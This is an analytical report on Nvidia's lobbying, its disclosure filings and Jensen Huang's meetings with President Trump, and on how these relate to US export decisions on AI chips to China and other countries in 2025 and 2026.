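# Nvidia's lobbying and White House access on AI chip exports

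## Disclosure rules and Nvidia's small Washington presence before 2025

The American company Nvidia designs the processors behind most of today's artificial intelligence systems. Since 2022 the US government has restricted where Nvidia may sell its most powerful chips, chiefly to keep them out of China, and the company has worked to loosen those restrictions. It reported spending nearly $5 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from about $90,000 in 2022. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Donald Trump repeatedly in 2025, and several decisions on chip exports that year favored the company. How much the lobbying or the meetings influenced those decisions is disputed. The answer depends partly on whom a company needs to persuade under the export rules, and partly on how much of that persuasion the disclosure law makes visible to outsiders.

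### Export controls on AI chips

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before selling certain goods to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS sets performance thresholds for AI chips, and a chip above the threshold needs a licence to go to China. Officials review the application under a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse it unless they find a strong reason to approve it. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government also claims authority over chips and other goods made abroad with American inputs or know-how, which matters for Nvidia because its main manufacturer is in Taiwan.

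Congress delegated this power to the executive branch, so an administration can tighten or relax the thresholds, or grant a licence, without a vote. The departments of Defense, State and Energy have a say alongside BIS, and under President Joe Biden, National Security Council staff in the White House led the policymaking.

The Wire China, a news magazine, interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials about how the chip controls came about. Biden approved them by early 2022. In August that year officials privately told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell its two flagship AI chips, the A100 and the newer H100, in China. The full rule followed on 7 October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which fell under the threshold. In October 2023 BIS revised the threshold and caught those two as well. Nvidia then built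 the H20, weaker again, to fit the 2023 rule. (The H200, which figures in the events of 2025, is a stronger chip than the H20.)

In 2023, while officials argued over the new threshold, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, according to one of The Wire China's sources. The other three departments and the White House rejected the idea. If that account is right, successfully lobbying Commerce would not have been enough to get the chip approved, even though Commerce writes the rules.

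China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 per cent in 2022 to 13 per cent in 2024, according to The Wire China. Sales to China almost tripled over that period, but sales elsewhere grew faster. Nvidia had therefore probably already lost a good deal of Chinese business to the export controls, and the next revision could affect about an eighth of its revenue.

### What the Lobbying Disclosure Act makes public

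The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbying firms and organisations with in-house lobbyists to register and file public quarterly reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains the requirements but does not have the force of law. An organisation with its own lobbyists must register once its lobbying costs pass $16,000 in a quarter. For an outside firm, the threshold is $3,500 of income from a client.

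Each report gives a good-faith estimate of the dollar total, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It also names the lobbyists, the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they contacted, and the issues they worked on, with any bill numbers. When a lobbyist is first listed for a client, the filer must disclose any senior government or congressional post the person held in the previous 20 years.

A company that files lobbying reports for its own staff must include in its total what it pays outside firms and the part of its trade association dues that goes to lobbying. The outside firms report the same fees separately as income, so adding the two sets of reports together counts those fees twice.

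The reports do not give the date of a contact, the official's name or what the lobbyist asked for, so an entry for the Commerce Department could stand for one phone call or twenty meetings with the secretary. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) notes that firms need not itemise their income by issue, so the filings do not show how much Nvidia spent on chip exports alone. The total also includes trade association dues without listing them separately. In a resolution published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors, shareholders complained that Nvidia listed four trade associations it supported in 2025 but did not disclose how much of its money each spent on lobbying.

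The lobbying disclosure law covers communication with the president, White House staff, political appointees and a few other groups, but not with most career civil servants, and career staff do much of the technical work on licences. The law also exempts communication that an existing licence requires, but not attempts to change policy.

Companies can calculate the dollar totals they report using the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes state and grass-roots campaigns but covers fewer executive branch officials. Nvidia did this in its report for the first quarter of 2026, so its recent totals may include some lobbying outside Washington.

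### Why a chief executive can stay off the forms

The law counts a person as a lobbyist only if someone pays them for the work, they make more than one lobbying contact, and they spend at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying activities, including preparation, over any three-month period. Three months contain about 65 working days, so an executive could spend about twelve full days preparing for and holding meetings with officials without legally becoming a lobbyist.

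U.S. House of Representatives guidance gives an example very close to Huang's case. The chief executive of a registered defence contractor flies to Washington to discuss a contract with a senior Pentagon official. He is not a lobbyist, because he spends less than a fifth of his time on lobbying, but the company must still include his plane ticket and a share of his salary in its quarterly lobbying total. It must also include the cost of the hours a research assistant spends on his talking points.

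A chief executive's meeting with the president about chip exports can therefore be a lobbying contact and still leave almost no trace in disclosure filings. Spending is reported as a rounded total, so a few thousand dollars of travel and salary would not be visible. The filing does not name the executive, and it need not list the White House among the bodies contacted, because that list covers only contacts by people who meet the definition of a lobbyist. The public learns about such meetings from reporters, official announcements and the participants.

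The gap extends beyond chief executives. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports, citing sources, that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke with government officials several times a day. Teter is not among the five lobbyists Nvidia named in its report for the first quarter of 2026. His absence does not establish a breach, because the conversations may have taken place in other months or taken up less of his time than they seem to. But the filing alone does not show that he had any part in the effort.

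### Nvidia's filings from 2022 to 2024

Nvidia spent only $90,000 on registered lobbying in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023, according to figures from OpenSecrets, which compiles lobbying filings, cited in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025). Before 2023 the company had said little in public about politics and often left advocacy to trade associations.

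The timing of Nvidia's first lobbying steps suggests a reaction to the export rules. The lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group registered to work for Nvidia effective 26 October 2022, nineteen days after the first chip rule, and declared international trade and national security as its subjects. ProPublica's *Lobbying by NVIDIA Corporation* lists the people the firm assigned, who came from both parties and included Sean Richardson, a former chief of staff to the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, and Drew Cantor, a former communications director for the Senate Republicans. A second firm, the Nickles Group, followed in June 2023.

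The advocacy group Accountable.US itemised the 2024 figures in *As Commerce Secretary, Will Howard Lutnick Put US Interests Ahead Of His*, a memo attacking Trump's choice of commerce secretary. The memo's purpose is hostile, but its figures come straight from the filings. Each of the two firms reported $80,000 a quarter, or $480,000 together for the first three quarters. One of the memo's headings wrongly gives that sum as the total for 2024. A fourth quarter at the same rate would bring the year to $640,000.

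The memo also lists $240,000 that Nvidia spent "while lobbying" the Commerce Department. That figure is everything Tiber Creek received in the nine months, and the firm also contacted the House and the Senate, so the share spent on lobbying Commerce cannot be known. Neither firm reported any contact with the White House or with the departments of Defense, State and Energy, the bodies that had reportedly overruled Commerce on a proposal favorable to Nvidia the year before.

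An independent calculation supports the 2024 figures. Minkin (2025), in *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes, Big Tech's Lobbying*, found that Nvidia's lobbying spending of $1.6 million in the first half of 2025 was 388 per cent more than a year earlier. That implies roughly $320,000 for the first half of 2024, the total of the two firms' fees.

Nvidia's 2024 total matches the fees of its outside firms, but it should have been higher if the company had been filing for its own staff. Nvidia's current registration for in-house lobbying took effect only on 31 March 2025. The earlier totals therefore seem to include only outside firms' fees, not salaries for Nvidia's own policy staff or travel costs for Huang. Some of the jump in 2025 reflects this change in what Nvidia had to report and the rest reflects more lobbying, but the filings do not show how much each contributed.

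Even allowing for missing staff costs, Nvidia was a minor presence in Washington. Minkin's figures imply that Meta spent about $13.6 million on lobbying in the first half of 2024, over forty times as much as Nvidia. In October of that year, Nvidia overtook Apple as the world's most valuable company.

Huang became more visible in Washington during 2023, as demand for AI chips lifted Nvidia's share price and Congress took up AI regulation. In September he joined other technology executives at a closed Senate forum on the subject. He endorsed neither candidate in the 2024 presidential election.

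Nvidia's lobbying did not stop the rules from tightening. The Wire China contrasts the company with the three largest American makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, which hired a well-connected lobbyist, sent many letters to Congress and the agencies, and cooperated enough to persuade many officials that narrow rules could work. Those companies kept much of their Chinese business. A former senior Commerce official recalled of Nvidia, "They wanted no line to be drawn," and thought the company might have influenced where the line fell if it had accepted that there would be one. These recollections come from people on the other side of the argument and may make the officials sound more reasonable than they were. Still, the sequence of events is consistent with their account. From 2022 to 2024, Nvidia's lobbying spending rose about sevenfold, if the 2024 estimate holds, while its position got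 worse. The controls seem to have prompted much of the lobbying in those years.

### The AI diffusion rule and Nvidia's change of tone

On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump returned to office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. It extended export controls, which had focused on China and a limited set of other countries, to the whole world because officials feared that Chinese buyers were obtaining chips through third countries.

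As Goldman describes it, the rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, faced no limits. Existing bans continued for China, Russia and other countries already under restrictions. All other countries, including friendly states such as Poland, Switzerland, Israel and Mexico, faced a cap on the number of advanced AI chips they could import. A government could negotiate a higher cap with Washington. The rule also restricted transfers of the "weights" of proprietary AI models, the learned numbers that make a trained system work. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency collects comments, in this case for 120 days. The Trump administration dropped the rule that spring.

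The caps threatened a different business from the one Nvidia had been defending. Nvidia was courting governments in the Middle East and elsewhere that wanted their own large data centres, and many of those governments were now in the capped group.

The industry fought the rule before it appeared. On 6 January the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group with Teter on its board, urged the administration to publish a draft for comment or leave the matter to Trump. The Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House committee on China had written to the commerce secretary on 2 January in support of the rule.

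Nvidia's statements on the rule, several of which Accountable.US collected, changed within weeks. In mid-December the company declined to discuss the plan, saying it did not comment on unpublished rules. By 8 January, with the rule still unpublished, it was warning that the rule would "threaten economic growth and US leadership". On the day of publication Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, called the rule "misguided" and a "regulatory morass", and said officials had drafted it in secret. He also praised the first Trump administration for laying the foundation of American success in AI and said he looked forward to a return to its policies.

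Finkle's post attacked the outgoing government by name and appealed openly to the incoming one, which was new for Nvidia. As recently as early December, when the Biden administration announced controls on chip-making equipment and software, Huang had told an interviewer that "interactions with the administration have been great", and the audience laughed. Asked that January about visiting Trump at his Mar-a-Lago resort in Florida, Huang said he would be delighted to have an invitation.

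## Spending, outside firms and hires in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia's reported lobbying spending rose nearly eightfold in 2025, to just under $5 million. That was also the year it began filing reports for its own staff. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by the political reform group Issue One, puts the 2024 total at $640,000, which matches the estimate based on outside firms' fees. Published totals for 2025 differ slightly. In December 2026, CBS News reported a much larger figure, $10.5 million, which needs to be considered separately.

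### Nvidia's quarterly totals

Nvidia spent $940,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, according to Quiver Quantitative, a data company that tracks lobbying disclosures. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* gives $620,000 for the second quarter and $1.9 million for the third. The shareholder resolution published by ICCR gives a total of $3,460,000 for the three quarters, which matches the sum of those figures. For 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported $1.29 million in the first quarter, and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives $1.25 million for the second.

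| Quarter | Reported lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $940,000 | Quiver Quantitative |
| Q2 2025 | $620,000 | Axios |
| Q3 2025 | $1,900,000 | Axios |
| Q4 2025 | $1,440,000 at first, later $1,460,000 | Quiver Quantitative |
| Q1 2026 | $1,290,000 | Nvidia |
| Q2 2026 | $1,250,000 | The Next Web |

In January 2026, Nvidia reported spending $1.44 million on lobbying in the fourth quarter of 2025. In the spring, Quiver Quantitative recorded a second filing for the same quarter, with identical wording but a total of $1.46 million, so Nvidia seems to have corrected its report.

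The four quarters add up to $4.90 million with the first figure and $4.92 million with the second. Issue One gives $4.95 million for the year, and the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises corporate influence on government, gives $4.97 million. Each is exactly $50,000 more than the corresponding sum. The difference probably comes from a further correction, as congress.wiki, an index of lobbying filings, lists amended reports for the first and third quarters. If those amendments together added $50,000, they would explain every published total, and $4.97 million would be the most current.

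Outside firms do not explain any of these differences, since Nvidia's total should already include their fees.

Nvidia's lobbying spending peaked in the third quarter of 2025 and then settled at about $1.3 million a quarter, which is still twice what the company spent in all of 2024.

### The firms Nvidia hired

At the start of 2025, Nvidia still used the two firms it had hired in 2022 and 2023, Tiber Creek Group and the Nickles Group. congress.wiki lists payments to Nickles of $320,000 over four quarterly reports, or $80,000 a quarter, the same rate as in 2024. Legis1, a site that summarises lobbying and legislative data, still listed Tiber Creek among Nvidia's outside firms after the third quarter of 2025.

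In August 2025 Nvidia added two more firms within ten days. The Vogel Group's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) took effect on 5 August and named six lobbyists. One, Alex Vogel, had been chief counsel to Republican Senate Majority Leader Bill Frist. Another, Kathryn Hendrickson, had worked in the White House and as deputy chief of staff to the US Trade Representative. The Vogel Group (2025) reported $40,000 in fees for the rest of that quarter.

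The lobbying firm BGR began working for Nvidia on 14 August. BGR Government Affairs (2026) reported $120,000 for the last quarter of 2025 and listed five lobbyists. One of them, Dan Greenwood, had handled relations with Congress for the White House and its National Security Council. Two others, Joseph Lai and Erskine Wells, once worked for Senator Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican. Wicker chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, which drafts the Senate's version of the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Lawmakers attach other measures to the NDAA because it nearly always passes.

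The largest team came from the law and lobbying firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, which registered ten lobbyists in the second half of 2025, according to Legis1. They included Nadeam Elshami, former chief of staff to the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi; John Reising, a former deputy chief of staff to the House Republican majority leader; and Alice Lugo, former chief counsel to the Democratic senator Bob Menendez. Legis1 presumes that the Edward Royce on the list is the former Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls.

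The Trump administration agreed in July 2025 to let Nvidia resume selling AI chips to China. That was before Vogel or BGR had started work, and Legis1's notice of Brownstein's registration refers to that reversal as a past event. None of the three firms could have helped bring it about unless they worked for Nvidia before they registered.

BGR and Vogel also listed contacts only with the House and the Senate in the reports described here. Nvidia probably hired them to lobby Congress, where members of both parties were attacking the July decision. BGR's connection to Wicker fits this reading, since the defence bill was an obvious place to add new chip restrictions.

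### Lobbyists on Nvidia's own staff

Nvidia named five in-house lobbyists in its report for the first quarter of 2026. Ned Finkle, who had attacked the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, is the only one with no former government post to declare. Of the other four, two have Republican backgrounds and two have Democratic ones.

Stewart Barber served in the first Trump administration, at the Office of the US Trade Representative from 2017 to 2019 and then in the White House until January 2021. Zachary Isakowitz worked at the Treasury for almost all of that administration, and then for the Texas Republican Michael McCaul until October 2023. McCaul had become chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that year.

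On the Democratic side, David Shahoulian was an assistant secretary of homeland security in 2021, after years as a lawyer for Representative Zoe Lofgren of California and the House Judiciary Committee. Flynn Rico-Johnson worked for Senator Amy Klobuchar and Representative Doris Matsui, and then for a member of the Federal Communications Commission until June 2025.

The filing shows that Rico-Johnson left Klobuchar's office in October 2018 and held several other jobs before joining Nvidia. Legis1 describes Rico-Johnson as a recent hire from the office of Klobuchar, a leading voice for stricter antitrust enforcement, and infers that Nvidia was preparing for a fight over competition policy. The job history weakens this inference, as does the fact that Nvidia had already listed competition policy among its lobbying subjects in the first quarter of 2025, before Rico-Johnson was available.

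Legis1 reports that three of the staff lobbied for the chip industry between leaving government and joining Nvidia. Barber and Shahoulian lobbied for the chipmaker Intel, Barber partly on export controls, and Isakowitz lobbied for the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). Nvidia has also reportedly hired Bruce Andrews, formerly of Intel, who is not among the five lobbyists it named.

### From one rule to several bills

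Nvidia's first in-house lobbying report, for the first quarter of 2025, named no bills. It listed export controls in general and one regulation, the AI diffusion rule, which it identified by number. Quiver Quantitative reproduces that entry as "Interim Final Rule (IFR) 00636".

By the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's lobbying disclosures listed legislation instead of the diffusion rule. The text recorded by Quiver Quantitative lists the Chip Security Act, the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 and a Senate amendment to that defence bill. In the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia listed the Chip Security Act again and added the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act and the NDAA for fiscal year 2027.

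The change suggests that Nvidia's main worry moved from the executive branch to Congress. Once the administration had become more favorable to chip sales, a new law was the most obvious way for opponents to stop them. The filings are only weak evidence for this, because lobbyists reuse their descriptions. The Vogel Group wrote in its report for the third quarter of 2025 that no specific legislation was pending "in 2025 Q1", the exact phrase in Nvidia's own report from six months earlier.

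The list of agencies is less likely to be boilerplate. In 2024, Nvidia's outside firms reported contacting only Congress and the Commerce Department. For the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia listed Commerce, the Treasury and three White House bodies under trade and export controls: the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It reported contacts with the departments of Defense and Energy under other subjects. It did not list the State Department, which has a say in export licences, under any subject.

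By then, Nvidia's registered lobbyists were talking directly to the White House staff who coordinate policy between departments. Nvidia had good reason to lobby beyond the Commerce Department, whose 2023 proposal had reportedly been rejected.

### How large the spending was

Nvidia still spent modestly on lobbying compared with other large technology companies. Issue One calculated that eight of them, including Nvidia, spent a total of $71 million on lobbying in 2025. Nvidia accounted for about 7 per cent of that.

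| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | up about 8% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62 million | up nearly 12% |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | down 2% |
| ByteDance (TikTok) | $8.3 million | down about 20% |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | nearly eight times as much |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | up about 70% |

Axios reports that Amazon, which is not in that analysis, spent $4.4 million in the third quarter of 2025, nearly as much as Nvidia spent all year. Nvidia spent $1.9 million that quarter, and AMD, its closest competitor in AI chips, spent $1.5 million.

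The growth in Nvidia's lobbying spending drew attention. Bloomberg named the company in the headline of *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026), although Nvidia accounted for less than 5 per cent of the $109 million. Bloomberg described record spending, White House visits and flattery of the president across the industry, and reported that Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta had all expanded their government relations departments.

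Issue One goes further and says the industry's spending "paid off", but a favorable decision after a rise in spending is weak evidence that the spending caused it. By Issue One's own figures, ByteDance cut its lobbying spending by a fifth in 2025, and in the same period Trump repeatedly delayed a legal deadline to sell or ban TikTok and then brokered a sale. Higher lobbying spending can't explain that outcome, so the claim is hard to accept as a general rule, though Nvidia's money was not necessarily wasted.

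In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $1.97 million on lobbying to Nvidia's $1.25 million, and OpenAI came within $50,000 of Nvidia, according to The Next Web. Anthropic and OpenAI together outspent Nvidia, but only Anthropic did so individually, and its lead predated the headline that the two companies "now" out-lobby Nvidia. Anthropic spent $920,000 in the second quarter of 2025, when Nvidia spent $620,000. Its spending in the second quarter of 2026 was up 26 per cent on the first, which implies about $1.56 million in that first quarter, compared with Nvidia's $1.29 million.

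Anthropic lobbied on export controls in late 2025, according to Axios, as well as on the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make American chipmakers serve domestic buyers before foreign ones. The comparison with Nvidia matters for export policy because Anthropic was not necessarily lobbying on Nvidia's side.

These sums are tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue, which was $215.9 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026, according to edgar.tools' *NVIDIA CORP*, a summary of the company's accounts. At that rate, Nvidia took in the equivalent of its 2025 lobbying budget in about twelve minutes. Its lobbying spending grew faster than its revenue, from roughly $3 for every million dollars of revenue in 2022 to $23 in 2025. But Nvidia could have spent far more, so the size of the budget is weak evidence of how much the company thought was at stake.

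### The $10.5 million figure and Tim Teter's role

On 1 December 2026, CBS News reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had helped run a lobbying effort worth "nearly $10.5 million" to preserve the chip industry's ability to sell technology to China. That amount is more than double the lobbying spending Nvidia reported for 2025.

The difference comes partly from the SIA, where Teter is a longtime board member. *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026), a short El-Balad news article on the CBS findings, puts the SIA's lobbying spending at a record $1.8 million in 2025, including $250,000 for outside firms. Adding Nvidia's $4.97 million brings the total to about $6.8 million.

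Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, compared the CBS total with the disclosures and concluded that the disclosures do not show where the remaining amount, about $3.7 million, comes from.

Spending in 2026 may explain the difference. Nvidia reported $2.54 million for the first half of that year, which leaves about $1.2 million, close to what it would spend in one more quarter at the same pace. Another combination fits almost as well. Issue One puts Nvidia's lobbying from December 2022 to the end of 2025 at $6.19 million, and adding the first half of 2026 and the SIA's $1.8 million gives $10.53 million. Both explanations are guesses based on arithmetic. If either is right, the CBS figure covers considerably more than one year and isn't comparable to the $5 million for 2025.

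Double counting could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Nickles, Vogel and BGR together reported at least $480,000, and Tiber Creek would add $320,000 if it kept its 2024 rate. The total would come near $3.7 million only if Brownstein charged far more than the others.

The filings also don't support calling the whole sum a China campaign. Nvidia reported lobbying on energy, quantum computing and workforce policy as well as trade. The SIA lobbied on federal research funding and supply chains, according to Legis1. The two totals overlap somewhat, because Nvidia's should include part of its SIA dues.

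Turner writes that Nvidia expanded its lobbying staff from 4 in 2022 to 34, but the 34 are almost certainly the registered lobbyists at Nvidia and its outside firms combined, and most of them would have had other clients too. Nvidia named only five lobbyists of its own in early 2026. Adding Brownstein's ten, Vogel's six, BGR's five and the four that congress.wiki lists at Nickles brings the total to 30, without counting anyone from Tiber Creek.

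Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, oversees the government affairs team from the company's headquarters in California, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026). Nvidia's *Public Policy Engagement* (2025) requires approval from government relations and legal, including the general counsel, before anyone lobbies a government or commits the company to a trade association. Teter was an engineer at a Lockheed Martin subsidiary and then spent 20 years as a partner at the law firm Cooley before joining Nvidia in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Legal Chief's Compensation Fell to $14.3 Million in 2025*.

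Nvidia's reported lobbying totals can depend heavily on how it accounts for his pay. The $14.3 million is nearly three times the company's lobbying budget for 2025. If Nvidia counted a tenth of it as lobbying, that $1.4 million would be more than a quarter of the reported total. Nvidia does not itemise its expenses, so outsiders cannot tell how it valued his time or whether it counted stock awards as pay.

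The evidence for his influence over the SIA is weaker. Turner reports that an unnamed former official of the association said Teter co-opted it to fight stricter controls on sales to China, and that another unnamed former industry official called him an "aggressive attack dog". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said on the record that the SIA had been "a very vocal advocate on loosening controls", but this describes the association's position, not who set it. Other members that sell chips abroad had their own reasons to want looser rules, so the SIA might have taken much the same position without Teter, though perhaps less forcefully.

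### Political money outside the lobbying totals

Nvidia has also begun preparing for campaign giving. It formed a federal political action committee (PAC) in August 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying*). A corporate PAC collects voluntary donations, mostly from employees, and passes them to candidates. It reports to the Federal Election Commission, and its donations do not count as lobbying expenses.

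Gifts and honours for officials can also fall outside the quarterly totals. According to Turner, the SIA honoured the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at an event in March while it was lobbying his department. Nvidia has reportedly donated to the new White House ballroom, which Trump is building with private money. Such a donation is not a lobbying expense, so it would not appear in the figures above.

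## Huang's meetings with Trump and the chip export decisions around them

Lobbying reports show little of Huang's own contact with Trump, but he has answered questions about it under oath. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*, reports that Huang said he speaks with Trump a handful of times a year, generally by phone and usually alone. Huang had sounded less restrained that June, when he told Boak (2026), in *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*, that the president "calls me in the middle of the night". Both descriptions could be accurate. Few of the calls have a public date, so a decision with no known meeting before it may have followed a phone call.

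### The Mar-a-Lago dinner and the H20 licence requirement

In early April 2025, Huang and his wife attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago. The chip industry expected the administration to restrict the H20, the strongest AI chip that Nvidia could still legally sell in China. Two unnamed people with knowledge of the plan told NPR that officials had been preparing the restriction for months and could have issued it that week, but that the White House put it on hold after the dinner (*Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, Michigan Public). One of them said Nvidia had promised new investment in American AI data centres.

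NPR could not establish whether Huang spoke to Trump that evening. Huang later told Boak that Trump had invited him and "asked a lot of questions", so they evidently talked, though perhaps not about chips. A third unnamed source told NPR that delays in the rule were partly due to a staff shortage at BIS, which had lost senior people in February. Such a shortage could delay a rule without anyone having influenced it.

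Any pause lasted only days. On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer. Also on 14 April, Nvidia announced plans to build up to $500 billion of AI servers in the United States with its partners over four years. Goldman (2025) notes in *Trump's Nvidia deal lays bare the contradictions in America's AI policy* that Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, called that day for "strict and simple export controls".

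Nvidia lost its main product for China even though Huang had dined at the president's club and the company had pledged an enormous investment. This is strong evidence that access to Trump was not enough to get a favorable decision. One could reply that a single dinner was too little access, and that the restriction held for only three months. But explaining every defeat by too little access would make it impossible to disprove the claim that access is enough.

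### The repeal of the AI diffusion rule

Huang's next public request concerned sales to the rest of the world. On 30 April, he told reporters in Washington that the administration should help "accelerate the diffusion of American AI technology" (King and Hordern, 2025, *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*). On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would repeal the rule.

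The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave reasons close to Nvidia's objections from January. The bureau said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, had supported the rule.

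The evidence that Huang caused the repeal is mostly timing. The wider chip industry also opposed the rule, and Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, presented the repeal as a rejection of Biden's AI policies in general. On 30 April, Huang said, "I'm not sure what the new diffusion rule is going to be". He seems to have expected a replacement without knowing its contents, which is odd if he was directing the policy.

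BIS took other steps that day that it described as tightening controls, including guidance warning companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The guidance fitted the government's security aims, but it also discouraged customers from buying from Nvidia's main Chinese competitor.

Huang travelled with Trump to the Middle East the same month, and the United Arab Emirates agreed to buy hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's best chips. *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Resume AI Chip Sales*, a post on the technology blog techovedas, puts the value at over $12 billion. The diffusion rule would have capped such sales. Windows Central, a technology news site, partly credits David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, with opening these markets. Sacks had been reversing Biden-era limits on chip sales abroad.

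### The return of the H20 and the 15% deal

Huang spent the next weeks trying to get the H20 decision reversed. He testified before Congress and courted White House officials who favored global business, according to a New York Times report excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*. In July he met Trump in the Oval Office. Citing two people familiar with the meeting, the newspaper reported that Sacks sat nearby in support and that, after nearly an hour, Trump said Nvidia's chips could return to China.

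This is the most direct report of a causal link in 2025, because it describes Trump making the decision in front of Huang. But its sources were unnamed, and people around a successful meeting have reasons to exaggerate its importance. Business Standard's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* tells much the same story but relies on The New York Times and CNBC, so it is not independent confirmation. Nvidia announced the meeting and the return of H20 sales together, and described the conversation as support for the administration's efforts on jobs and domestic manufacturing.

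In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these chip sales to China as a condition of the sales. The evidence of direct contact on this decision is Trump's public statement that he personally negotiated the deal with Huang, which Razdan reported in the South China Morning Post. The WIRED article *Why Trump Flip-Flopped on Nvidia Selling H20 Chips to China* calls the arrangement "legally dubious" and quotes Trump's defence that the H20 was "obsolete" but "still has a market".

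Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, replied that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". A 15% payment did not reduce any danger the H20 posed, and if the chip was harmless, the government had little security reason to restrict it.

### The H200 approval

By late 2025 the administration was discussing whether to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. On 19 November Huang attended a Saudi investment forum in Washington where Trump spoke. The two met on 3 December to discuss export controls, according to a single unnamed source in Reuters' *Jensen Huang Held White House, Capitol Meetings on Export Controls* (2025). The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Huang confirmed the subject but gave no details, and that he said he had "no clue" whether Beijing would let Chinese companies buy the chip.

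Huang also met Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee that day, according to Fortune (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said he should testify "publicly and under oath" instead of holding secret meetings. The National (2025) reported her remarks and said some White House officials had national security concerns about selling the H200. In June 2026 Huang declined an invitation to a committee hearing, writing in a letter (Nvidia, 2026) that he was "unable to attend".

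Trump approved H200 sales on 8 December, five days after the meeting, in return for 25% of the proceeds. Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* that, according to Huang's sworn testimony, Trump asked for 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump settled on 25%. Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift for us".

The testimony shows that the president bargained over the terms of an export licence directly with the company that wanted it, but it is much weaker evidence that Huang persuaded him to approve the chip. Officials were already considering approval before the December meeting, and Trump may have more or less decided to allow the sales, since he opened by asking for half the proceeds. Huang influenced the government's share, if his account is right, but did not get the rate he wanted.

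Nvidia had also committed $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom in October 2025. The company said the gift was unrelated to its business interests. YAC News compared the payments, meetings and approvals in *Trump approved Nvidia China chip sales after intelligence warning* (2026) and found no document showing an agreement that connected them.

### Trade talks, Sacks and revenue

Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different explanation for the July reversal, telling CNBC that it was linked to trade talks with China, which had recently agreed to supply rare earth magnets to American companies. He had a reason to prefer this account, since a trade concession is easier to defend than a favor to one company.

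The trade explanation also fits April better than the access explanation. NPR's sources said people in the industry had assumed that the trade war would soon bring tight controls on the H20. On this view, the administration restricted the chip as the dispute grew and allowed sales again as part of a settlement. But trade talks with China explain little about the repeal of the diffusion rule, which mainly affected other countries. The trade explanation also doesn't rule out Huang's influence, since he may have persuaded Trump that the United States would lose little by conceding the H20.

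Sacks's influence is harder to separate from Huang's. Techovedas describes the two as promoting a shared message that America would win by exporting its technology, but the available accounts do not show who convinced whom. Sacks may already have believed this, in which case Huang had an ally inside the White House and the policy might have changed without Huang. If Huang persuaded Sacks, he was influencing policy through an adviser, and a list of his meetings with Trump would understate his role.

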